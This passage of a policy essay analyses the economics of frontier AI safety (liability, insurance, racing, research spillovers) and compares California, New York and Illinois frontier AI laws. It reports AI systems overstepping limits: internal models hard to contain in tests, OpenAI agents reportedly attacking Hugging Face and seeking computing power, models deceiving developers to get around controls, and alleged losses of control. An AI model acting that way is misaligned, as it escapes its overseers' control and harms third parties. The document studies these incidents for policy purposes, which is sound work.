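A disaster could still drive customers away from every developer, which gives the industry a collective reason to protect strangers. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one careless operator could turn the public against them all. They set up a body to inspect and grade plants, and Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

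AI developers have a similar interest in preventing the first great AI accident, but each also has reason to leave the work to others. If a disaster would cost the industry $200 billion in lost business, a developer with a tenth of the market might expect to lose about $20 billion. Its carelessness also endangers its competitors' $180 billion. The nuclear owners organised themselves only after an accident. Federal regulators who could revoke a licence also backed them, and scholars Trout cites think the threat of stricter regulation helped keep the arrangement going.

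### Racing for market share

A developer that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that did not. Competition still encourages some safety work. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win a great deal of business, so every developer works on that problem. Work on preventing rare catastrophes wins few customers, and a company that neglects it will usually face no consequences for years. Trout argues that racing therefore distorts the kind of safety research companies do, as well as the amount.

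The pressure is greatest on companies that could fail. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at roughly 75 times its annual revenue, and the company was spending about one and a half times its revenue on research and development. Investors who pay that much expect very fast growth. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt either by earning too little or by causing an accident. A firm that mostly fears earning too little spends less on care than we would expect from its limited assets alone, while a firm that mostly fears an accident may spend too much. Startups that are quickly spending investors' money look more like the first kind. Many of their leaders also believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will shape the future, which gives them little reason to slow down.

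In economic theory, competition does not necessarily reduce safety. When customers can judge safety and switch easily, firms may compete on it and may even spend more on it than the public would want. Judging competition's effect on frontier AI safety therefore requires evidence of what developers have done.

Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey, 70% of machine-learning researchers said society should give safety research more priority. These are signs of neglect, but a company can move its safety staff to other teams without doing less safety work, and researchers in most fields think their field deserves more attention.

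Changes to the companies' written commitments are better evidence, because the companies gave competition as a reason. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to say it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors pushed ahead.

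Kaplan may well be right. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the public may end up with equally dangerous models built by less careful people. But that describes a market failure, so it doesn't answer the charge that markets underprotect the public. A company in this position believes caution is worthwhile only if everyone exercises it, so it needs an outside body to bind its rivals too.

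The newest evidence is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

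If competition overrode every other concern, the companies would presumably be selling these models already. So the report is some evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, at least for decisions about release. Its account of what happens before release is more worrying. The companies built the models even though they had trouble controlling them, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report also describes employees' fears, which are not a measure of how dangerous the models are.

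### Research that helps rivals

Even a developer with time to spare may do too little safety research, because its rivals would get much of the benefit. If a technique for controlling AI agents cost $300 million to develop and saved each of five developers $100 million in accident costs, it would be worth $500 million to the industry. But no single developer would pay $300 million to save itself $100 million, so none would develop the technique unless the developers shared the cost.

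AI safety research fits this description fairly well. It consists mostly of ideas, which are easier to copy than factories, and much of it is basic science that someone has to pay for long before it produces anything useful. More competition can make the problem worse, because when more companies divide the same market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the research.

Some safety research avoids this problem because it improves the product. Developers have spent heavily on using people's ratings of answers to train models, which makes the models better behaved and much more pleasant to use. The problem mostly affects research with no quick commercial use, such as ways to prove that a very capable system will stay under control. There is little evidence from other industries. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries spent more on controlling pollution,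 as this theory predicts, but later work contradicted it.

Spillovers also make the public safer when rivals copy a safety technique, so it would be a mistake to stop the copying in order to reward the inventor. It is more sensible to fund the research through government grants or money pooled by developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could in principle organise the pooling, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the nuclear industry's inspection body.

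### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance might address several of these failures without a regulator, because insurers collect information about risk and lose money when their customers have accidents. But insurance can also make customers careless because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Trout's model starts with an ideal world in which everyone is rational and well informed, and liability leads firms to take the right amount of care. It then adds real-world failures, such as judgment-proof firms, racing and overconfident founders, which usually push care below that level. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, but insurers also raise it through their efforts to prevent losses, which can include inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover dangerous practices and paying for safety research. If these efforts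 outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Insurers can therefore improve matters only where such failures exist, since firms in the ideal world already take the right amount of care.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends heavily on whether the insurer can see what the developer is doing. Suppose the law required the developer in the earlier example to buy $500 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $5 billion a year without the precautions and $1 billion with them (taking the probabilities as annual). If the insurer can check, the developer spends $1 billion on precautions to save $4 billion in premiums, which is the right result. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, so the developer has no financial reason to take care. It would skip even a precaution that had the same effect and cost only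 $0.3 billion, which the $50 billion firm would have bought without insurance to protect its own assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes more generally that a duty to insure tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

Insurers have a mixed record in other industries, and Trout uses it to work out when they do well. American car insurers funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and they were testing this long before the government did. Drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients keep damaging information out of court, which reduces what the insurer pays without improving security. Insurers have also sometimes coached employers more on avoiding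 discrimination lawsuits than on avoiding discrimination.

Several conditions seem to favour real prevention by insurers. They try harder with a few large companies than with thousands of small customers. They also try harder when a single loss could ruin the insurer, because they can't wait to learn the risk from a long run of claims. Specialist insurers, particularly mutuals owned by their policyholders, do better than general ones. Clear and strict liability also helps, because an insurer that can't argue its way out of a claim can avoid paying only by preventing the accident.

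Frontier AI has some of these features. There are only a few major developers, the worst losses would be huge, and the industry is young and full of optimistic founders. Trout concludes that insurers could help a lot with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties but probably won't do so unprompted, because the overconfident companies that most need cover are the least likely to buy it. Trout proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only. It would encourage them to form one specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, and would forbid them to meet the requirement through an insurer owned by a single developer, since that would bring in no outside scrutiny.

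If a developer must have cover and only one insurer offers it, that insurer can demand expensive precautions and the developer cannot switch to a more lenient one. The insurer would have reason to demand them, because insurers care about losses and are largely indifferent to what prevention costs the customer. It could also pay for research that no developer would fund alone, because it would benefit from fewer accidents at all of them. But a mutual belongs to the companies it inspects, which do care about the cost. They might agree on lax standards, or on standards that a new competitor could not afford. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not pay for the research. That interest deserves some weight, but the article finds little case for compulsory cover of routine failures, even though an AI insurer might welcome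 such a requirement.

The amount of cover available is a more serious limit. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A $500 billion disaster would use up nearly half of that surplus. In the earlier example, adding a $20 billion policy to the firm's own $50 billion would raise what it saves by taking care from $0.4 billion to only $0.56 billion, still well short of $1 billion. Private insurance of this size would have to encourage care through the insurer's demands, because the premium alone would be too weak an incentive.

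Insurers have meanwhile moved away from AI risks. Existing liability policies probably cover most of the small accidents that AI causes today, though few mention AI. These policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which together account for many of the catastrophes people fear from AI. In 2025 more insurers began to add exclusions for AI itself. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Some insurers have instead written policies specifically to cover AI.

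Insurers dislike any risk they cannot estimate, and many were surprised in the 2010s when old policies turned out to cover cyberattacks, so the exclusions do not show that they consider AI too dangerous. Still, the exclusions weaken the argument that private insurance will discipline developers on its own. A company without cover has more of its own money at stake, but no insurer inspects it, and if it cannot pay, its victims go uncompensated.

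### Regulation, stronger liability or compulsory insurance

None of this shows that regulators would do better. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that regulation also misses the right level of care, because the regulator does not know enough about each firm's risks. A rule may be too strict for a safe firm and too lax for a dangerous one. Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using them together generally works best. AI regulators know even less than usual about these risks, because developers hold most of the information and the technology changes every few months. Public bodies with expert staff can also have accidents, as the UK institute's test showed.

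Supporters of the business-led case can reasonably reply that if weak liability is the problem, the state should strengthen it and leave the engineering to the companies. Stronger liability would help most with harm to third parties and with developers that avoid lawsuits. Legislatures could declare that developers owe a duty of care to third parties, or make them strictly liable for certain catastrophes. They could also make a parent company liable for its AI subsidiary, so that more assets would be available to compensate victims.

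Courts could award larger damages to make up for the cases in which developers escape liability. If developers escape four times in five, damages of five times the harm would restore the full deterrent. For the $500 billion disaster, that means $2.5 trillion, far more than the net assets of any developer that Trout examined. Even to make the precautions in the example worth their cost to the developer, the award would have to be at least $625 billion. Larger damages therefore work for moderate harms but not for the largest ones, where the developer could not pay.

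Compulsory insurance deals with developers' inability to pay, up to the amount of cover that the market can supply. It helps much less when developers escape suit, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. If courts hold developers liable one time in five, the fair premium for full cover falls from $1 billion to $0.2 billion when the developer takes care, and the saving is again too small to motivate that care. Requiring developers to hold more assets would be simpler, but Shavell points out that it shuts out firms that could have paid for the expected harm. In the example, a rule demanding $125 billion would reduce competition by leaving frontier AI to a few very large firms.

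Curbing the race among AI developers requires a rule that binds all of them. Stronger liability helps because it makes carelessness more expensive for every developer, but a startup that expects to run out of money next year will not worry much about a lawsuit five years away. Either a statute or an insurer that covers every developer could set a common minimum standard, but a statute would not depend on an insurance market that has yet to form.

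Liability does little for shared research, as the nuclear industry shows. From 1975, American law required plant owners to share the cost of any very large accident after it happened, but they did not build an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. Grants or a jointly funded insurer would address research more directly. Only prevention can help with disasters so large that no developer or insurer could pay for them, especially those that might leave nobody to sue.

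The choice between rules and lawsuits can also depend on how much society gains from the activity. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes and that some activities are worth more to society than to the firms that carry them out. AI may well be one of these activities, since a developer collects only part of the value when its AI helps create a new drug or improve a school. Fear of mistaken lawsuits can then deter firms from useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that the state may do better to set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for firms that meet them. Their argument uses concern for innovation, the usual reason for opposing regulation, to support some regulation.

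Regulation can also make liability work better. A victim's lawyer has a better chance of proving carelessness after reading what a developer promised to do and what it reported when something went wrong. In the worked example, the developer with $500 billion ignores a one-in-five chance of being held liable but takes the precautions once the chance rises above one in four. A law that required only documents and reports might be enough to produce that change, if the documents contained something a court could use.

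## What the state frontier laws require and whether they change conduct

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI mainly by requiring developers to document how they assess catastrophic risk, what they found before releasing a model, and what went wrong afterwards. Developers must then follow some of what they write. Whether these laws make anyone safer depends on what the documents must contain and what a developer loses by ignoring them.

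Only California's SB 53 is in effect so far. It began to apply in January 2026, so the evidence on conduct covers eleven months in one state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, officially the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's main duties don't begin until 2028.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model in 2028, when the California, New York and Illinois laws all fully apply. The developer used 8 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train the base model and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Both amounts count under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold of 10²⁶, so this is a frontier model. The final RAISE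 Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* count operations in the same way.

A fixed threshold will cover more models as developers use more computing power. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, says only a handful of models qualify now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

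The developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet every duty in the three laws. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies are in this group. A developer with $400 million in revenue would still have to publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers, so a smaller one could apparently ignore those duties without risking a fine under these laws.

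In New York and Illinois, the developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops or operates the model there. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. This is registration rather than licensing, because neither act lets officials reject a developer on the grounds that its model is dangerous.

The developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. All three acts list the same ten topics for the framework to cover, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

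While its staff use the model, the developer sends each state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. When it releases the model, it publishes a report that covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and says how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

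If a model escapes its user's control and causes death or bodily injury, that is a critical safety incident. The developer must report it to California within 15 days of discovering it, and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

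The California and Illinois acts forbid retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This protects a safety tester but not a sales engineer who discovers the same danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of protected employees. Other employees in both states can use general whistleblower law to report that the company has broken the act. In California that is little help if the danger is legal, but Illinois's general law also protects an employee who warns a supervisor or board member of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

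Illinois requires an independent audit every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the publication rules, and signs a report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
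|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
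| State's first summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were stricter. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage, according to CSIS, and New York dropped a similar one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill originally set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the more lenient version on 27 March 2026.

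### How documents could make a model safer

Supporters call the approach "trust but verify." Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, took the phrase from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had set up after vetoing Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that developers have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and the government checks what they say. They add that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. On this view, much of SB 53's value is the evidence it gives the next legislature.

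The laws could also reduce risk directly. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Before SB 53, it could quietly skip the test when a rival was about to release a model. Now skipping the test breaks the law if the promise is in the developer's framework, and falsely claiming to have run it is a separate violation. Competitors face the same rule, so each is under less pressure to skip tests to keep up with the others.

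Reports to the state, by contrast, cover unreleased models, which customers and journalists cannot see, and they could warn officials of a danger before it reaches the public. Audits make both kinds of document more believable because someone outside the company has checked them against what its staff did.

The laws leave the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the developer. None of the three sets a maximum acceptable risk, prescribes a test or requires anyone's permission to release a model. A developer can comply by publishing a risk limit and staying within it, even if most people would find that limit alarming. Two other requirements were proposed but never became law. The earlier version of RAISE would have required safeguards against unreasonable risk, and SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

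The fines are too small by themselves to change a large developer's decisions. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that has only just crossed the revenue threshold. A company that cared only about California's fines would need to expect a thousand maximum penalties before a precaution that costs $1 billion was worth buying. The laws must therefore work mostly through customers who read the reports, employees who object to a broken promise, officials who ask questions, and courts.

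The laws might affect conduct most through the courts. New York and Illinois expressly deny individuals a right to sue for violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. But the acts leave other legal claims in place, and Akerman considers it unsettled whether private plaintiffs could use a violation of the Illinois act to support a consumer-protection claim, for example. A company's broken promise could also help victims prove it was careless.

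Perault and Ramaswamy claim that such procedures "don't meaningfully improve safety", and they imagine a malicious developer who builds a compliance department and releases harmful technology anyway. They are therefore partly right, because these three acts would still allow the release. But the developer would first have to publish an assessment that revealed the danger or lie about it. Lying is a violation, and an honest assessment would draw the attention a malicious developer wants to avoid. Their objection is stronger when the developer is merely careless, because it could honestly publish a poor assessment.

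### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

Many safety frameworks predate California's SB 53, so the number online in 2026 does not measure the law's effect. The legislature found in the bill that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing and publishing them. Twenty leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law mirrored existing industry practice.

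The legislature said it acted because some developers reported too little or too inconsistently. SB 53 added legal duties to follow the framework, send regular summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report incidents, along with the protection for safety staff. The incident reports and internal summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received or how useful they are.

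Anthropic's actions in 2026 show how hard it is to trace SB 53's effect on public documents. The law did not prevent the company from dropping its training commitment in February, because a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. An enforceable promise is worth less if the company can withdraw it a month before it would start to constrain the company.

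In April, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview. SB 53 treats a model as deployed when outsiders receive it for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, so the law probably required a report. That may explain why Anthropic published one for a model that was not on general sale. The law cannot explain the report's length, because it required far less than 244 pages and Anthropic had published long reports on its models for years.

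SB 53 seems to have failed a harder test in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake.

The definitions help explain why. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack can count as a catastrophe, but only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Even the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face requested is only a tenth of the damage threshold. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger a report without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

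New York and Illinois copied these definitions, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from the summer of 2026 would have dropped the requirement of actual harm. That seems sensible, because aviation regulators learn a great deal from near-collisions, and a law that applies only after someone is injured misses the equivalent information about AI.

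SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and requires the developer to follow that framework. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework that its testers did not carry out, it could have violated the law even though it was not required to report the attack. The state would have to prove the violation from records that OpenAI holds.

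In the clearest public complaint about compliance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an accusation, and the outcome depends on exactly what OpenAI's framework promised. But it illustrates the publication theory. An outside group read a company's promise, checked whether the company had kept it, and could name a law that the company might have broken, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused OpenAI of bad faith.

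California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been active, though mostly under older laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and wider monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, and his office accused it of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The suit relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public.

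So far, nobody can point to a developer that clearly became more careful because of SB 53. This is only weak evidence against the law, because a company that ran an extra test to avoid embarrassment in its next report would have no reason to say why, and the attorney general may still be deciding how to respond to the Midas complaint. But supporters cannot claim success either, and the incident that most resembled what they had warned about fell outside the reporting rule they wrote.

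### Frameworks that promise very little

Charlie Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", supports laws like SB 53 but sees a serious weakness in it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a "barebones" framework that describes its practices "in cursory and general terms", though Musk often warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Because SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors do.

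The problem gets worse when promises are binding. The Midas Project can make its accusation against OpenAI because OpenAI committed to specific assessments. A company that promises only to consider loss of control where appropriate will almost never break its word. Lawyers at the more careful companies may therefore advise them to replace definite commitments with vague ones. If the companies do so, SB 53 could leave the public with less useful frameworks than the voluntary system produced.

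The damage may be less than that. A developer that greatly weakens its framework has to publish and justify the change, which invites unfavorable comparisons with the old version. Large customers may also prefer suppliers that give details. And the public can learn something about a company from its choice to publish only a cursory framework. These pressures evidently haven't been enough to sway xAI.

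New York's RAISE Act may do better than California's law because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and add reporting requirements. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could, and he raises possible constitutional limits. If xAI's framework becomes much more specific in 2027 and nothing else has changed, New York's requirement for detail will be the most likely reason.

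### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Illinois added audits to check whether developers follow what they publish. Bullock calls the provisions well designed but predicts a "race to the bottom" because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who asks hard questions may lose the next year's contract to a more lenient one. The ban on fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because the developer can pay in full and then hire someone else. With perhaps a dozen possible clients, a specialist firm would have a strong reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

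Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008. Financial auditors have it too, but they work under detailed standards, and a regulator can punish them. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing has almost none. The act doesn't license auditors or expressly empower any agency to write rules for them. Bullock thinks the main restraint on a lenient auditor would be the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something goes wrong.

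Publication offers some protection. The auditor must explain its methods, list its conflicts of interest and name the lead auditor who signed the findings. If an auditor approves a developer shortly before an obvious breach, the public will know who signed the report. The protection would be stronger if the state chose the auditor, or if the developer had to keep the same one for several years, because the developer could not then threaten to replace it.

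Trade groups go further and doubt that audits help at all. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that an audit mandate would add "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", and notes that even the European Union's code of practice lets developers assess themselves in some cases. The paper offers no evidence about safety, and no state had an audit mandate to study when CCIA wrote it. CCIA's later objection to the Illinois bill, quoted by Akerman, is more concrete. It said the state was ordering companies to go through a process for which the state had no "infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators." CCIA wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done.

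Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that large accounting firms and others were already building the necessary expertise. Developers also have until 2028, about eighteen months from the governor's signature. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both face audits, supported the bill. Their support suggests that they expect to manage the audits, although an established company may also welcome a rule that its smaller rivals will find harder to meet.

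CCIA is probably wrong that audits can add no safety. The Midas Project had to notice for itself that documents seemed to be missing, while an auditor would routinely check for them and could also see whether the tests behind them took place. Illinois has partly fixed the lack of verification, but it still lets developers decide what to promise. If a developer's framework is cursory, an auditor could confirm that the developer followed every word of it, and the public would still learn almost nothing about the danger.

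### Why start with transparency

The laws' light demands can be a reason for people who worry about overregulation to support them. In AEI's October 2026 report on the three laws, John Bailey sees mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of SB 53 partly supports his view. Its drafters thought hard about loss of control in 2025, but within a year an actual loss of control fell outside the definition they wrote. A detailed code of required tests and safeguards would have relied on many more predictions that could prove wrong, and a company might have spent its effort meeting outdated requirements.

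The same episode also exposes a weakness in Bailey's position. A transparency law needs definitions too, and when they are wrong, the government misses the events it most needs to know about. California partly planned for this by ordering an annual review of which models and developers its law covers, but the review leaves out what counts as an incident. New York and Illinois told their agencies to recommend changes to any part of their laws.

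Bailey and Bullock disagree less than their institutions might suggest. Bullock also thinks SB 53's light touch was a good choice, but he objects that states lack the staff and rule-writing power to make the published documents useful. Someone who accepts both arguments would keep the transparency laws, expect only modest benefits from them for now, and worry mainly about what comes next. Bailey's claim is about a "start", and a first step can be correct without making anyone much safer. Singer and colleagues likewise call SB 53 a critical first step and do not want it to be the last.

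### Finding out whether the laws work

To judge whether the laws work, researchers will have to look at what developers do, because counting catastrophes will not settle the question. Suppose the laws cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.2%, which would be a great success. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 98% with the laws and 90% without them. A decade without a disaster would be likely either way, so it would be only weak evidence that the laws had worked.

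Several kinds of evidence would be informative:

- **Changes in frameworks.** A researcher could score each framework for specific, checkable commitments before SB 53 passed, after it took effect and again after New York's stricter wording applies.
- **Promises kept.** For every promised test, someone would record whether the developer ran it before release and whether a bad result led to a delay or a new safeguard.
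- **Performance of safeguards.** Outside testers could attack successive models in the same way each year and measure how often the safeguards fail.
- **Near misses.** Developers would report escapes and break-ins that hurt nobody, along with the number of tests they ran, so that a company doing more testing would not look more dangerous.

Each comparison would still need a baseline for what developers would have done without the laws. Developers below the revenue threshold are a natural choice because they have lighter duties, but they are smaller and may always have been less thorough. Companies that sell in Europe face similar demands under the EU's code of practice, so an improvement in 2026 could just as easily result from that code as from California's law. With only about a dozen large developers, a change at one company could look like a trend.

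The states will collect some of this information. Frameworks and model reports are public, so anyone could start scoring them now, and Illinois's machine-readable summaries should make that easier. From 2028, Illinois's audits will show whether developers keep their promises, provided the auditors are competent and the redactions are light. The confidential summaries of internal risk may be the most revealing documents, but only officials will read them.

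The biggest gap is in the reporting of near misses. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year, in anonymous and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but the state's count has to include only those that injured somebody or met one of the other narrow tests. The first report could accurately show no incidents for the year of the Hugging Face attack.

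## What state rules cost and whether states should make them

Even a law with modest benefits is worth having if it costs almost nothing. Critics of state AI laws say the costs are large, and they worry more about the patchwork of state laws than about any single statute. Many also argue that states shouldn't be the ones to regulate a technology that companies sell nationwide. This second objection doesn't depend on the first, since even a cheap rule might be better left to Congress.

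### How a patchwork creates costs

A company that offers a chatbot in a dozen states has to find out what each state requires before it changes the product. Suppose complying with the first state's law costs $100,000 in legal advice, staff training and new notices. If the other eleven states have nearly identical laws, each might add $10,000, for a total of $210,000. If the laws differ so much that the company has to start again each time, the total is $1.2 million. The number of laws therefore matters less than how much they differ, and Jones reports that definitions, duties and enforcement vary from state to state.

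Some compliance work recurs every year. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, objected that California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would force small firms to hire compliance staff or pay vendors just to handle individual notices and appeals.

Differences between states' duties can be a nuisance without being a conflict. For example, a frontier developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's longer one. Duties would conflict if one state required chatbots to check users' ages with identity documents and another forbade companies to collect those documents. That is conceivable, given Brennen's finding that the parties are split over age verification, with stronger checks more common in Republican-backed bills.

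The third cost comes from redesigning a national product to suit the strictest state. Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, call this the "California Effect". California has about 14% of the country's economy, so most national companies would rather adopt its standard everywhere than leave the state. Companies in other states and their customers then pay for a rule written by legislators they didn't elect.

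Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer make a stronger version of this argument in an early 2026 R Street Institute article. They say that even the richest AI companies cannot afford to train a model to two different standards, and that a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour for everyone. They are right that a company cannot easily confine a training rule to one state. But the frontier laws require documents and reports, not particular training methods, and a developer can send much the same report to three states.

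A Tennessee chatbot law fits their argument much better. According to Engine, SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. It also lets individuals sue for $150,000 and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model. If courts read the law that broadly, a developer in Seattle would have to train its national model to comply with Tennessee criminal law. The developer may not be able to avoid this by leaving Tennessee, because, as Perault and Ramaswamy point out, anyone can download an open-source model and its developer can't keep it out of a particular state.

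Critics sometimes overstate the burden of state rules by adding these two costs together. A company would bear both in full only if it faced duties that truly conflict. If it follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, it pays for unwanted strictness but avoids most of the expense of running fifty versions. Running separate versions brings that expense but avoids most of the unwanted strictness.

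### How many bills become law

Most state AI bills fail. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, or about one in eight. In 2024, 634 were introduced and 99 enacted. Other totals for laws enacted in 2025 range from 131 to more than 180, mostly because the groups counting them define an AI law differently and stopped counting on different dates.

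In 2026 legislators introduced more bills but seem to have passed fewer. Engine counted over 1,500 bills in 45 states. Brennen counted 109 laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. Ten of the states that had not passed one, including California, were still in session, so the final count will be higher.

Many of the bills would cost AI companies nothing. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme was the government's own use of AI, with 223 bills. Future of Privacy Forum identified only 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies' AI, even indirectly. Companies still have to track bills that may never pass, and a lobbyist in every state capital is expensive. But citing a thousand bills as the burden on industry overstates it, because most of those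 bills have not become law.

### What the main estimates measured

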